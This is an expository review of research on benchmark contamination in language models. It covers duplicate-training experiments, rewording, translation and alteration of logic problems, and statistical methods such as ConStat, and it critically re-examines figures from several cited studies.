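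On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, whether the duplicates were exact or semantic. The model had apparently learned something that applied to every story from this generator, perhaps a good method for weighing evidence or a regularity in how the generator writes about guilty and innocent suspects. An evaluator who used the same program to write new MuSR stories would find no score gap between the old and new stories, even though training on the benchmark had raised the score.

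The formula for a contaminated score holds p, the accuracy on unseen problems, constant. The MuSR result shows that exposure can also raise p, much as task familiarity does.

The ZebraLogic results are harder to interpret. Training on exact duplicates raised accuracy by 11.5 points on the seen half and 6.5 on the unseen half, which suggests both memorization and more general learning. But about half of the benchmark was already in Olmo 3's training data, so many of the "unseen" puzzles were not new to the model. With 500 puzzles in each half, the five-point difference also has a margin of error of up to about 6 points. Spiesberger and colleagues give no separate starting score for each half, so one half may have been easier.

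Training on semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and combining all three changes lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the combined changes moved the puzzles and their worked solutions too far from the originals. On this evidence, a reworded grid puzzle helps a model much less than a reworded MuSR story.

Training on non-duplicate texts with embeddings similar to those of the benchmark problems made little difference on MuSR and MBPP and lowered the ZebraLogic score to 22.9%. Similar subject matter alone therefore doesn't explain the gains.

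Spiesberger and colleagues call the overall pattern shallow generalization, meaning that training on duplicates helps with unseen problems from the same benchmark but not with related benchmarks. For logic, the evidence that it doesn't help with related benchmarks is weak. The control for MuSR was True Detective, a set of difficult mystery puzzles on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, while guessing gives about 24%. A model scoring this close to chance may not show a modest improvement. The control for ZebraLogic was ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, so better deduction might not have raised the score. In programming, where the control was more closely related, training on semantic duplicates raised the control score by almost 12 points.

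### A smaller dose

In those experiments, the models trained on nothing but duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which they mixed 500 semantic duplicates of MuSR stories into 9,500 ordinary training examples, with four duplicates for each seen story. They compared the resulting models with models trained on 10,000 clean examples. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models were ahead by these margins, in percentage points:

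| Model | Seen stories | Unseen stories |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

The two Qwen results are more convincing than Olmo's. The two versions of Olmo did equally well on unseen stories after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

Spiesberger and colleagues describe the dose as a natural rate, but they estimated it from duplicates of MBPP. Their search of Olmo's data had found no duplicates of MuSR. The experiment shows that duplicates can matter even when they make up only 5% of the fine-tuning data, but not that any company's model has had this much exposure to a logic benchmark.

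### LeakScale: answers that can only be remembered

A model that improves on a logic puzzle after training may have remembered the answer or worked it out. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) removed the second possibility by using tasks whose answers can't be derived. For example, a task might ask for all records with a value of at least X, where X is represented by an arbitrary code and could be 3, 5, 7 or 9. The value for each code appears only in a private list, so a model that hasn't seen the list can only guess.

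Singh divided 2,048 such tasks, half in the database language SQL and half in Python, into two groups. For each model and language, he trained two adapters, small sets of added weights that modify a model. He trained one on the answers to the first group and the other on the answers to the second, so he could compare results on the same task with and without exposure. This comparison controls for differences in difficulty between seen and unseen tasks and, because both adapters had the same amount of training, for the general effects of fine-tuning.

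| Model and language | Not exposed | Exposed | Effect of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | +3.2 points |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | +7.2 points |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | +10.7 points |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | +4.3 points |

All four effects were statistically significant and averaged 6.3 points. The average was almost the same (6.3 points) when Singh paraphrased the tasks, but fell to 4.1 points when he renamed the database columns or data fields. The code stayed the same in every version, so the models could still use it to look up the answer. A reworded logic puzzle may not contain such a clear cue.

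The effects are small compared with perfect recall, which would have raised accuracy by about 75 points. Assuming the models either remembered an answer or guessed, they remembered between 4% and 14% of the answers, even though each appeared 64 times in the training data. But the size of the effect depends on experimental choices. Singh applied the adapters at a reduced scale, between 0.28 and 0.44, and used a different randomness setting for one of the four combinations. An evaluator therefore can't correct a published score by subtracting these numbers from it.

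*LeakScale* includes no logic task, but its design would suit Knights and Knaves. Researchers could train one adapter on half of the puzzles and another on the other half, then test both on every puzzle. The difference between the two adapters on a given puzzle would measure memory of that puzzle. Any improvement they shared over the original model would have to come from something more general.

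### Recall, format and method

The effect of exposure in these experiments ranges from pure recall to real improvement at the task. *Memory Dial* (2026) describes a training method that increases memorization by controlled amounts. Its results for the small model GPT-2 are close to pure recall, since accuracy rose steadily on seen questions but stayed flat on unseen ones. *Hubble* (2025) reports a similar result for test questions inserted into the pretraining data. Some came from WinoGrande, which consists of pairs of almost identical sentences with different answers. Seeing one sentence of a pair did not help the models with the other.

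If recall is the problem, evaluators can use new puzzles or change the old ones so that the memorized answer is wrong. Changing only the names or the order of the clues may not be enough, since a model can still recognize the puzzle.

A model can also gain points by learning the format. It may learn to list every person's role, fill in a grid correctly or stop after the final answer. New puzzles in the same format won't remove this advantage. Evaluators can reduce it by giving every model the same solved examples or practice on separate puzzles before the test, and by counting formatting errors separately from wrong deductions.

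When a model has learned how to solve a type of puzzle, as GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 at least partly did with Knights and Knaves, its higher score on that type is genuine and needs no correction. To find out how far the skill extends, evaluators need larger puzzles and other kinds of deduction problems, including some the model has probably not practiced much.

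## Rewriting problems without changing their logic

An evaluator who can't find out what a closed model was trained on can rewrite the test problems in a form that probably wasn't in the training data, while keeping their logic the same. A model that relied on remembering the original text should do worse on the new version, while one that worked out the answers should do about as well as before. This method, called re-encoding, needs only black-box access. A drop in score is hard to interpret, however, because the rewritten problems may simply be harder.

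### Six versions of the Mia problem

| Change | Premises | Conclusion to judge |
|---|---|---|
| New name | Every violinist reads music. Nobody who reads music is bored. Tom is a violinist. | Tom is bored. |
| Nonsense predicates | Every florp is a dax. No dax is a wug. Mia is a florp. | Mia is a wug. |
| New order | Nobody who reads music is bored. Mia is a violinist. Every violinist reads music. | Mia is bored. |
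| Equivalent sentences | Anyone who doesn't read music isn't a violinist. There is no bored person who reads music. It is false that Mia isn't a violinist. | Mia is bored. |
| Another language (French) | Tous les violonistes lisent la musique. Aucune personne qui lit la musique ne s'ennuie. Mia est violoniste. | Mia s'ennuie. |
| Formal notation (Prover9) | all x (Violinist(x) -> ReadsMusic(x)). all x (ReadsMusic(x) -> -Bored(x)). Violinist(Mia). | Bored(Mia). |

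Changing a name in a problem leaves most of the text intact. Replacing the predicates with nonsense words removes nearly all the original wording and prevents the model from relying on what it knows about the subject. A short program can make both changes and shuffle the premises. Replacing sentences with equivalent ones or translating them usually requires a person or another language model, and both make mistakes.

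Translation can introduce errors that are easy to miss. In German, a male violinist is a *Geiger* and a female one a *Geigerin*. If the first premise is about every *Geiger* and the third calls Mia a *Geigerin*, a program that converts the text into logic may treat these as two unrelated predicates. Nothing would then follow about Mia's mood, so the label would become uncertain.

### Checking that the label is still "false"

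Renaming is the easiest change to check. If every old word gets its own new word, each line of the original proof carries over. The version with equivalent sentences needs a new proof. In first-order logic, its premises are:

- ∀x(¬ReadsMusic(x) → ¬Violinist(x))
- ¬∃x(Bored(x) ∧ ReadsMusic(x))
- ¬¬Violinist(Mia)

To test the label, a solver adds the conclusion, Bored(Mia), and looks for a contradiction.

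1. Violinist(Mia), because the two negations in the third premise cancel out.
2. ReadsMusic(Mia). If Mia didn't read music, the first premise would mean that she wasn't a violinist.
3. Bored(Mia) ∧ ReadsMusic(Mia), from the added conclusion and line 2.
4. Line 3 contradicts the second premise.

The premises and the conclusion can't all be true, so the label is still "false". The solver should also check that the premises alone can all be true. If a program mistakenly replaces both "violinist" and "bored" with "florp", the premises become "every florp is a dax", "no dax is a florp" and "Mia is a florp". These contradict each other, so a solver could "prove" any label.

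A rewritten problem can keep its label even if its logic has changed. Adding the premise "Mia is not bored", for example, would leave the label as "False" but make the problem trivial. A stricter check uses the solver to test whether any premise could be true while its replacement is false, or vice versa.

### LogiQAte

*Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (Borah, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of equivalent sentences that uses FOLIO. Its benchmark, LogiQAte, has 1,108 rewritten questions: 272 on first-order logic, 300 on family relations, 284 on number series and 252 on directions.

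In the logic part of one study, GPT-4o reduced FOLIO problems labeled true or false to two short premises and a conclusion each. It then rewrote the premises with at least four logical transformations each, such as double negation or turning "if A then B" into "if not B then not A". Prover9 and two computer science students checked the results.

Borah and colleagues report an average relative drop in score of 28.8%. A fall from 50% to 40%, for example, would count as a 20% drop. They describe 28.8% as the average for six models, but it matches the average for only four of them. The average for all six is about 34.5%. The 28.8% figure also covers all four tasks, including number series in which planet names or long codes replace the numbers. On the logic questions alone, the six models lost an average of about 18 percentage points, or 21% of their score.

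These are the logic results without solved examples or instructions to reason step by step. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Reasoning model | Before rewriting | After rewriting | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Yes | 98% | 56% | 42 |
| o4-mini | Yes | 92% | 68% | 24 |
| Qwen QwQ-32B | Yes | 77% | 61% | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 78% | 68% | 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 82% | 69% | 13 |
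| GPT-4o | No | 86% | 74% | 12 |

Across all four tasks, most of the reasoning models lost a smaller share of their score than the other models. But on the logic questions, the two strongest reasoning models lost the most. The rewriting may have changed the meaning of some sentences, and this may have most affected the models that follow the wording closely.

In one published example, the original premise is that any game selling over a million copies will make a top-ten list. The rewritten premise makes such sales necessary for a place on the list but not sufficient. GPT-5's response noted this and concluded that the game in question need not be on the list. Borah and colleagues count this as an error and attribute it to GPT-5 reversing the implication, but the model had interpreted the rewritten premise correctly.

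The standard illustration has a similar problem. It rewrites "Humans are mammals" as a denial that, if something is not an animal, then some human is not a mammal. Denying "if A then B" means asserting A and denying B, so the rewrite also claims that something is not an animal. These are only two examples, and two undergraduates scored up to 99% on both versions of the benchmark, so such faults may be rare, or people may guess the intended meaning.

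In all three prompting conditions, two of the smaller models that Borah and colleagues also tested each have the same logic score before and after rewriting, which looks like a copying error.

Even if every sentence were correct, the drop would reveal little about contamination. The baseline questions are GPT-4o's simplified versions of the FOLIO originals, so neither version would match a model's memorized FOLIO text word for word. LogiQAte mainly measures how well models handle stacked negations.

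Borah and colleagues argue that models rely more on memorization after rewriting. They applied Min-K%++, a gray-box test that looks for unusually high probabilities among a text's least likely words, to the open model Llama 3.1 8B. The AUC was 56–59% on the rewritten logic questions and 49–53% on the simpler ones. But Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, before the rewritten questions existed, so it can't have memorized them. The higher AUC is more likely due to the rewritten questions' repetitive phrasing ("it is not the case that ...").

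### When the new version is harder

In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a randomized trial with people to estimate how much harder a problem becomes when it is disguised. They took 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which solvers work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from translated examples, and changed the spelling by swapping letters consistently. They wrote the rules for these swaps by hand to preserve the patterns that solvers need. In Turkish, for example, the vowel in some suffixes depends on the vowel before it, so the new spelling has to keep certain vowels paired.

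Each of 172 people got one of six relatively easy puzzles, in either its original spelling or a disguised one. The average score was 21.7% on the originals and 16.0% on the disguised versions, a drop of 5.7 points. Participants were unlikely to have seen the puzzles or to know the languages, so memory probably doesn't explain the drop. Khouja and colleagues suspect that the odd spelling made people try less hard.

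On the same six puzzles, the models' average score fell by 8.6 points according to the paper's main text and 12.8 points according to its appendix. Subtracting the human drop of 5.7 points leaves 2.9 or 7.1 points to attribute to memory and prior knowledge. The reasoning models fell by only 5.8 points, about as much as people did, so this comparison provides no evidence that these models had an advantage on the original puzzles.

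The human estimate is rough, though. Random answers would have scored 9.2%, which means many participants were close to guessing. The difference between the groups was statistically significant in one analysis (p = 0.041) but not in another (p = 0.059).

The trial also doesn't separate memory of a puzzle from knowledge of its language. Khouja and colleagues therefore tested some models on five puzzles from the 2025 competition that had not yet appeared online. Disguising the new puzzles lowered scores about as much as disguising the older ones, so memorized puzzles can't be the whole explanation. The drops were largest for widely used languages, at nearly 60 points for the Japanese, Finnish and Italian puzzles. The same issue arises when an evaluator replaces PrOntoQA's cats and carnivores with nonsense words. The model can then use neither its knowledge of cats nor any memory of the question,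 and the score gap combines the two effects.

The choice of nonsense words also affects performance. *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (2023) reports that, in one test, ChatGPT did worse when relations were named with random strings such as "yufevh" than with plain labels such as "r1". The model splits an unfamiliar string into several tokens, which can make it hard to process as one word.

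By contrast, *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) reports that when researchers disguised the rules of 35 games, random strings caused the least trouble and ordinary dictionary words in the wrong places caused the most. With such words, the Mia problem would begin "Every teapot is a cloud", and the model would have to solve it without relying on what it learned about teapots in training. The two results may differ because the tasks differ or because models have improved. Either way, an evaluator should try more than one set of words.

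Formal notation itself affects difficulty. In *Intermediate Languages Matter* (Beiser, Penz and Musliu, 2025), seven models translated PrOntoQA and ProofWriter problems into one of four formal languages, and a solver then solved them. Average accuracy was 65% with first-order logic, 60% with a differently written version of the same logic, and 54% and 46% with two logic programming languages. The best language also varied by model. The small model Llama-8B averaged 52% with first-order logic and 7% with answer set programming, one of the two logic programming languages. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, averaged 85% with first-order logic and 89% with answer set programming when it had enough room to write out its reasoning. A change of notation could therefore lower one model's accuracy by 45 points without lowering another's, even without contamination.

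### Comparing the gap with other models' gaps

If rewriting makes the problems harder for every model, other models can show how large a gap to expect. Suppose a model scores 85% on the original problems and 73% on the rewritten ones, a gap of 12 points. Five reference models, which the evaluator believes are clean, have an average gap of 8 points:

| Reference model | Rewritten problems | Original problems | Gap |
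|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 62% | 12 |
| B | 62% | 72% | 10 |
| C | 73% | 81% | 8 |
| D | 84% | 90% | 6 |
| E | 93% | 97% | 4 |

Plain subtraction leaves 12 − 8 = 4 points unexplained. The ConStat method (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) uses the reference scores to predict the suspect model's score on the original problems. It ranks the reference scores on each version, pairs them by rank and fits a smooth curve through the pairs. Here, the curve predicts that a model with 73% on the rewritten problems will get 81% on the originals. The suspect model got 85%, so the unexplained difference is again 4 points.

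The two methods can also disagree. Suppose another suspect model scores 62% on the originals and 50% on the rewritten problems. Its gap is also 12 points, so subtraction would again leave 4 points unexplained. But the curve predicts 62% on the originals for a model at this level, which leaves no unexplained gap. The methods differ because the normal gap depends on how good the model is, and subtraction uses the same average gap for every model.

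ConStat then estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling both the problems and the reference models. An evaluator would need this step in the example, where an excess of 4 points could easily be chance. On 204 problems, the margin of error for the first suspect's 12-point gap is at least 4.4 points, even with paired scores.

Dekoninck and colleagues call a model contaminated if its benchmark score is higher than expected from its performance elsewhere, whatever the cause. A positive ConStat result is therefore not direct evidence that the problems were in the training data. A developer could produce the same result without training on FOLIO by making a hundred versions of a model and keeping the one with the highest FOLIO score.

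If the reference models are contaminated too, ConStat measures only how much more inflated the tested model's score is than theirs. Dekoninck and colleagues tested each of their 20 reference models against the others and removed one, an early version of Mistral 7B, because it looked contaminated.

The comparison also assumes that rewriting affects the suspect model as it would affect a clean model of the same ability, which is harder to check. The results on spelling and notation give reason to doubt this, because reasoning models lost less from disguised spelling, and one model did badly with a notation that worked well for another. The reference set should therefore include models that reason in a similar way to the suspect. If a new model outscores all the reference models, as the strongest closed models often do, the curve has to be extended beyond the data.

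### What rewriting leaves in place

All six versions of the Mia problem have the same answer and essentially the same proof. A model that learned the answer or the proof from the original may still benefit, much as Olmo 3 benefited from rewritten MuSR stories.

ConStat's validation shows that a rewording test can miss contaminated models. Dekoninck and colleagues deliberately contaminated small models by training some on original benchmark problems and others on reworded ones. When they compared scores on original and reworded problems, ConStat detected 89% of the models trained on the originals. When they replaced the reworded problems with newly generated ones of the same kind, it detected 98% of all the contaminated models.

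On GSM8K, the rewording comparison missed exactly the models that had trained on reworded problems or had made only one pass through the data. Dekoninck and colleagues consider these the more realistic kinds of exposure. Among the 20 reference models, the rewording comparison found no contamination, while the comparison with new problems found four cases. A rewording test would probably not detect contamination in a closed model that had trained on FOLIO only once.

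A translated problem can help a model in the same way. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (Abbas, Shammaa and Awad, 2026), the researchers fine-tuned four small open models on English training data plus none, some or all of a benchmark's test questions in Arabic. They then tested the models on the original English questions. On MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark, all four improved as the share of Arabic questions grew:

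| Model | No Arabic test questions | All test questions in Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0% | 28.4% |

Two detectors that work on the English text mostly missed the exposure. Min-K%++ did worse than guessing for all four models. The other, a hidden-option test, gave a strong signal only for Llama. It shuffles the options and checks whether the model recalls the hidden one's original position.

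The study has some weaknesses. The exposed models trained on more text than the unexposed ones, so some of the improvement may not come from the test questions. Gemma began below the 25% expected from guessing. Results were also mixed on XQuAD, where Mistral's score fell sharply. XQuAD puts the answer in a passage the model can read during the test. Logic problems resemble XQuAD more than MMLU in this respect, since their premises are in the prompt. The MMLU result shows that exposure in one language can raise scores in another, but not how large the effect would be for FOLIO.

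Abbas and colleagues suggest checking whether a model gives the same answer in English, Arabic and French. After full exposure, the share of matching answers rose from 27% to 85% for Gemma, but only from 24% to 31% for Mistral, which had gained the most on the English test. They present the check as a diagnostic rather than proof. It would be even less informative for a strong model on logic problems, because a model that can solve the Mia problem should answer "false" in all three languages whether or not it has seen the problem before.

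The most systematic study of rewriting as a remedy is *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It proposes two measures for any way of updating a benchmark:

- **Fidelity** is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, on the original and the updated version.
- **Contamination resistance** is the share of updated questions on which a model gets the same result before and after training on the original benchmark.

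Comparing average scores isn't enough, because rewriting can change which questions a model gets right without changing its average. Suppose a clean model gets questions 1, 2 and 5 right in the original version and questions 1, 2 and 4 right after rewriting. It scores 60% both times, but the results match on only three of the five questions, so fidelity is 0.6. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about attempts to suppress memorized answers while a model generates text. If a method suppresses too much on half of the questions and too little on the other half, the average can look perfect even though the method suppresses the wrong amount on every question.

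Sun and colleagues tested 20 strategies on ten open models and five benchmarks, none of them about formal logic. They used three detection methods to select models that appeared clean, then contaminated these models by fine-tuning them on the benchmarks. The results below are for the heavier of two levels of contamination, which used three passes through the benchmark and no other data. The combined rewrite adds background context, synonyms and new sentence structures, and changes any answer options.

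| Rewriting method | MMLU fidelity | MMLU resistance | GSM8K fidelity | GSM8K resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.852 | 1.000 | 0.737 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.859 | 0.864 | 0.742 |
| New sentence structure | 0.910 | 0.858 | 0.840 | 0.747 |
| Into Chinese and back | 0.872 | 0.865 | 0.985 | 0.737 |
| Into French | 0.801 | 0.863 | 0.766 | 0.743 |
| Into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.855 | 0.742 | 0.750 |
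| Combined rewrite | 0.686 | 0.889 | 0.790 | 0.761 |

Light rewriting hardly reduced the effect of contamination. Heavier rewriting helped slightly but changed the test. Translating GSM8K into Chinese altered the clean models' results on 26% of the questions and raised resistance to contamination by only 0.013. No strategy was significantly more resistant on all five benchmarks than leaving the questions unchanged.

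Translation did work on RepliQA, a set of questions about invented people and events, where the Chinese version scored about 0.96 on both measures. A model that has memorized an arbitrary fact in English may be unable to retrieve it in Chinese. The high fidelity is less impressive if the clean models failed most of these questions in both languages, as seems likely.

Some of the low fidelity came from plain mistakes. One rewrite of "At what age can you vote?" added "in the United States", which made the original answer wrong. A solver would catch many such errors in logic problems, but it can't measure how much harder a new version is for a model.

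Outsiders can't calculate either measure for a closed model, but they can test a rewriting method on open models first and drop it if it has little effect on contaminated ones. Sun and colleagues found that the four strategies that generated new questions with new answers were significantly more resistant to contamination than the unchanged benchmark, on both benchmarks where they could be used, but had considerably lower fidelity.

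## Changing the facts, structure or answer of a problem

A model that has memorized FOLIO's labels can still answer a reworded problem correctly if it recognizes the problem, because rewording keeps the label. An evaluator can remove this advantage by changing the problem so that the old answer is wrong. The memorization score for Knights and Knaves puzzles uses the same idea.

Suppose again that a model solves 60% of new problems, saw 30% of a benchmark and remembers every answer it saw. Its score depends on what it does with the exposed problems:

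| Test | What the model does with exposed problems | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems | Recalls the label, which is right | 72% |
| Reworded problems | Recalls the label, which is still right | 72% |
| Altered problems that it doesn't recognize | Works out the answer | 60% |
| Altered problems that it recognizes | Recalls the old label, which is now wrong | 42% |

In the last case, the score gap is 30 points, which equals the exposed fraction α. Alteration can therefore detect smaller amounts of exposure than paraphrasing can. For a model that scores 85% on FOLIO's 204 validation problems, an 8-point gap after paraphrasing would require about 35% exposure. If the labels change and the model still gives the old ones, 8% exposure would produce the same gap.

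However, the 42% underestimates the model's ability, because it would score 60% on new problems. Altered problems mislead models that rely on memory, so they are better for detecting recall than for replacing the original score.

### The Mia problem with a different answer

To alter the Mia problem, replace the premise "Mia is a violinist" with "Mia is not bored" and ask whether Mia is a violinist:

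- Every violinist reads music: ∀x(Violinist(x) → ReadsMusic(x))
- Nobody who reads music is bored: ∀x(ReadsMusic(x) → ¬Bored(x))
- Mia is not bored: ¬Bored(Mia)
- Conclusion to judge, "Mia is a violinist": Violinist(Mia)

The label is now *uncertain*, because the premises are true in both of these situations:

| | Violinist(Mia) | ReadsMusic(Mia) | Bored(Mia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia plays the violin | True | True | False |
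| Mia has never touched an instrument or a score | False | False | False |

Mia is a violinist in one and not in the other, so the premises prove neither the conclusion nor its negation. A solver reaches the same result by checking that the premises are consistent with each of them.

A model that has memorized the old label will answer "false". A model that has memorized the old chain of reasoning (violinist, reads music, not bored) may run it backward and answer "true". This is affirming the consequent, the mistake of concluding A from "if A then B" and B. People and models make it on problems they have never seen, so "true" is weak evidence of exposure. "False" is stronger evidence, because few ordinary mistakes produce it. But a model trained on closed-world questions, where anything unprovable is false, could also answer "false" without having seen the Mia problem, unless the prompt clearly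 offers "uncertain" as an answer.

Some alterations leave the label unchanged. If the new premise were "Mia is bored", it would follow that she doesn't read music and so isn't a violinist. The label would still be "false", and a model could answer correctly from memory. The evaluator also shouldn't change every label to "uncertain", because a model that gives that answer whenever it can't solve a problem would then score well.

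### FOLIO with false premises

Evaluators can also change a problem's facts without changing its logic. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu et al., 2023) compared how models performed on 11 tasks under normal conditions and unusual ones, such as adding in base 9 instead of base 10. For the logic task, one author rewrote the premises of 81 FOLIO problems to contradict common sense, and another checked them. The researchers prompted the models to decide, without using world knowledge, whether the conclusion was necessarily true, necessarily false or neither. In an invented example, if all corgis are reptiles and all reptiles are plants, then it is necessarily true that all corgis are plants.

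A separate check tested whether the models had understood the new premises. It asked, for instance, whether "All corgis are reptiles" or "All corgis are mammals" was definitely true given the premises, so guessing would score 50%. The four models date from early 2023 and are many generations old:

| Model | Comprehension check | Original, step by step | Rewritten, step by step | Original, direct answer | Rewritten, direct answer |
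|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.4% | 98.8% | 82.7% | 93.8% | 74.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90.3% | 65.4% | 42.0% | 79.0% | 43.2% |
| PaLM 2 | 70.6% | 88.9% | 74.1% | 84.0% | 66.7% |
| Claude 1.3 | 55.2% | 40.7% | 17.3% | 27.2% | 16.0% |

Claude barely beat guessing on the comprehension check, so the gap between its scores on the original and rewritten problems is weak evidence about its reasoning. GPT-4, working step by step, solved 80 of the original problems and 67 of the rewritten ones. It failed only one original, so there were either 13 problems it solved only in the original form and none it solved only when rewritten, or 14 and one. If rewriting made no difference, a split as uneven as either of these would occur less than once in a thousand times.

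Misunderstood premises may explain part of GPT-4's gap, even though it passed 97.4% of the 310 checks. The 81 problems had nearly four changed premises each on average, so if GPT-4's errors were spread evenly, it would have misread a premise in about one problem in ten.

The way Wu and colleagues chose the 81 problems also widened the gap. They took every problem for which GPT-4 judged all the premises true and its judgment of the conclusion matched the label. GPT-4 could have gotten the originals right by judging the conclusion without using the premises, so its 98.8% is not a typical FOLIO score. The FOLIO paper had reported 64% on the dataset's test set, with a different prompt.

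### World knowledge or exposure?

False premises, like nonsense words, remove the benefit of both the model's knowledge of the subject and any memory of the text. A model that had never seen FOLIO could therefore show the same gap if its knowledge interfered with reasoning from false premises.

Recall of the labels does not explain the gap especially well. The rewriting replaced words but apparently kept the logical structure, so a model that recognized a problem could still have used the old label. Wu and colleagues also used a revised version of FOLIO that was not yet public, although an earlier version was.

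They give more direct evidence about world knowledge from 1,204 unaltered FOLIO problems. They asked each model whether it considered each premise and conclusion true, false or uncertain. They then used logistic regression to estimate how several factors changed the odds of a correct answer: the number of premises, the shares of premises that the model considered true, false or uncertain, and whether its opinion of the conclusion matched the label.

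All four models were more often right when they judged more of the premises true and when their judgment of the conclusion matched the label. They did worse when they judged more premises false or uncertain. These judgments would have made no difference if the models had relied on deduction alone. Most of the effects were statistically significant.

This is also mild evidence against wholesale memorization. A model that had memorized every label would get implausible problems right as often as plausible ones. But plausible problems may also be easier for other reasons, such as shorter proofs. The regression controls for the number of premises but not the number of proof steps.

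Wu and colleagues note that their method can underestimate ability if the unusual version is harder. Base 11, for instance, has an extra digit. The method can also overestimate ability if the unusual version was in the training data too, or if the model finds a shortcut. For example, a model that has memorized a problem about dogs could be given a version about headphones, change "headphones" back to "dogs" and give the answer it remembers. They found no good way to prevent this in the logic task and suspect that it partly explains the fairly high scores on rewritten problems. They also found that models that scored higher under normal conditions usually scored higher under unusual ones, and conclude that reasoning and recitation can coexist in the same model.

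An evaluator could separate the effect of believable content from the effect of prior exposure to FOLIO by writing new, unpublished stories in both believable and unbelievable versions. If a model scores 16 points higher on believable versions than on unbelievable ones in FOLIO, and 12 points higher in the new stories, only the remaining 4 points could reflect exposure to FOLIO.

### The same bias in newer models

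Newer models also do worse when the premises conflict with what they know. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on six datasets. On problems whose conclusions followed from the premises, the models averaged 72% when the conclusion was believable and 58% when it was not.

One of the datasets was their own CounterLogic, which has 1,800 problems covering nine forms of argument. A program builds them from groups such as Siamese cats, cats and felines, sometimes reversing the order to get false statements such as "All cats are Siameses". GPT-4o then turns them into ordinary English. Half the arguments are valid, and believable and unbelievable conclusions are equally common. Since the problems were new, memorized answers can't explain a gap.

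Averaging the results for three of the datasets gives a more complicated picture than the overall 14-point gap:

| | FOLIO | Simple syllogisms | CounterLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believable conclusions, all models | 88.5% | 95.7% | 75.6% |
| Unbelievable conclusions, all models | 73.1% | 68.5% | 71.3% |
| Gap, all models | 15 points | 27 points | 4 points |
| Gap, o3-mini | 15 points | 0 points | 2 points |
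| Gap, DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 70B) | 15 points | 1 point | 4 points |

The last two rows are for reasoning models, both from early 2025. They had almost no gap on the two datasets whose creators controlled which conclusions were believable, but a full-sized gap on FOLIO.

Belief bias probably doesn't explain most of the FOLIO result. Joishy and colleagues asked each model whether a conclusion was factually true and sorted the problems by its reply, without rewriting any premises, so the two groups contain different problems. A conclusion about an invented person has no real-world truth value, and stories about invented people may also be harder.

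Another of their experiments supports this reading. Before giving the model the problem, they asked it in a separate message whether the conclusion was factually correct. This method, which they call Flag & Reason, halved the average gap from 14 to 7 points. The gap fell from 27 to 11 points on the syllogisms, as one would expect if the question helped models separate fact from logic, but it stayed at 15 on FOLIO.

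They also replaced the nouns in the syllogisms with random strings. The models did best with believable content, worse with random strings and worst with unbelievable content. World knowledge therefore helps when the content is believable and hurts when it is unbelievable. Comparing these two versions adds both effects together, so it will usually produce a larger gap than a comparison with random strings, even for a model that has never seen the problems.

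The gap also depends heavily on the type of argument. On CounterLogic, it was small for modus ponens but more than 30 points for two forms that involve negation. One of them, disjunctive syllogism, concludes B from "A or B" and "not A". The average gap across nine equally common forms was only 4 points, so the models must have done slightly better on unbelievable conclusions in some of the others. An evaluator who altered only a few FOLIO problems could get a very different gap depending on the arguments in them.

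### "None of the others"

For multiple-choice questions, an evaluator can change the correct answer without rewording the question. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which became the new correct answer. A model that has memorized the old answer won't find it among the options and has to rule out each of the remaining ones.

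They used 13,346 questions from MMLU, the public general-knowledge benchmark, and 950 questions from Spanish university entrance exams that had never been published. Both sets were available in English and Spanish. The models answered without solved examples. These are some of the accuracies in English:

| Model | Public, original | Public, altered | Private, original | Private, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
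| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 92% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 85% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 87% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 70B) | 72% | 60% | 60% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 72% | 14% |
| Average of all 16 models | 65.9% | 30.3% | 68.6% | 36.3% |

Sánchez Salido and colleagues report that models lost an average of 57% of their score on the public questions and 50% on the private ones. They interpret the difference as a sign of contamination and both losses as a sign that models rely on memory.

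Most of the loss probably has a cause other than memorization. The models' average score fell by 36 points on the public set and by 32 on the private questions, which they are very unlikely to have memorized. Exposure to MMLU explains at most the remaining 3 or 4 points, which could also come from differences in subject and difficulty between the two sets.

GPT-3.5's score of 9% is well below the roughly 25% it would get by guessing, so something made it avoid the new option. One plausible reason, suggested by Sánchez Salido and colleagues, is that "none of the others" is a common option in exams but rarely the right one. A model that has learned this will do badly on the altered questions whether or not it has seen the originals.

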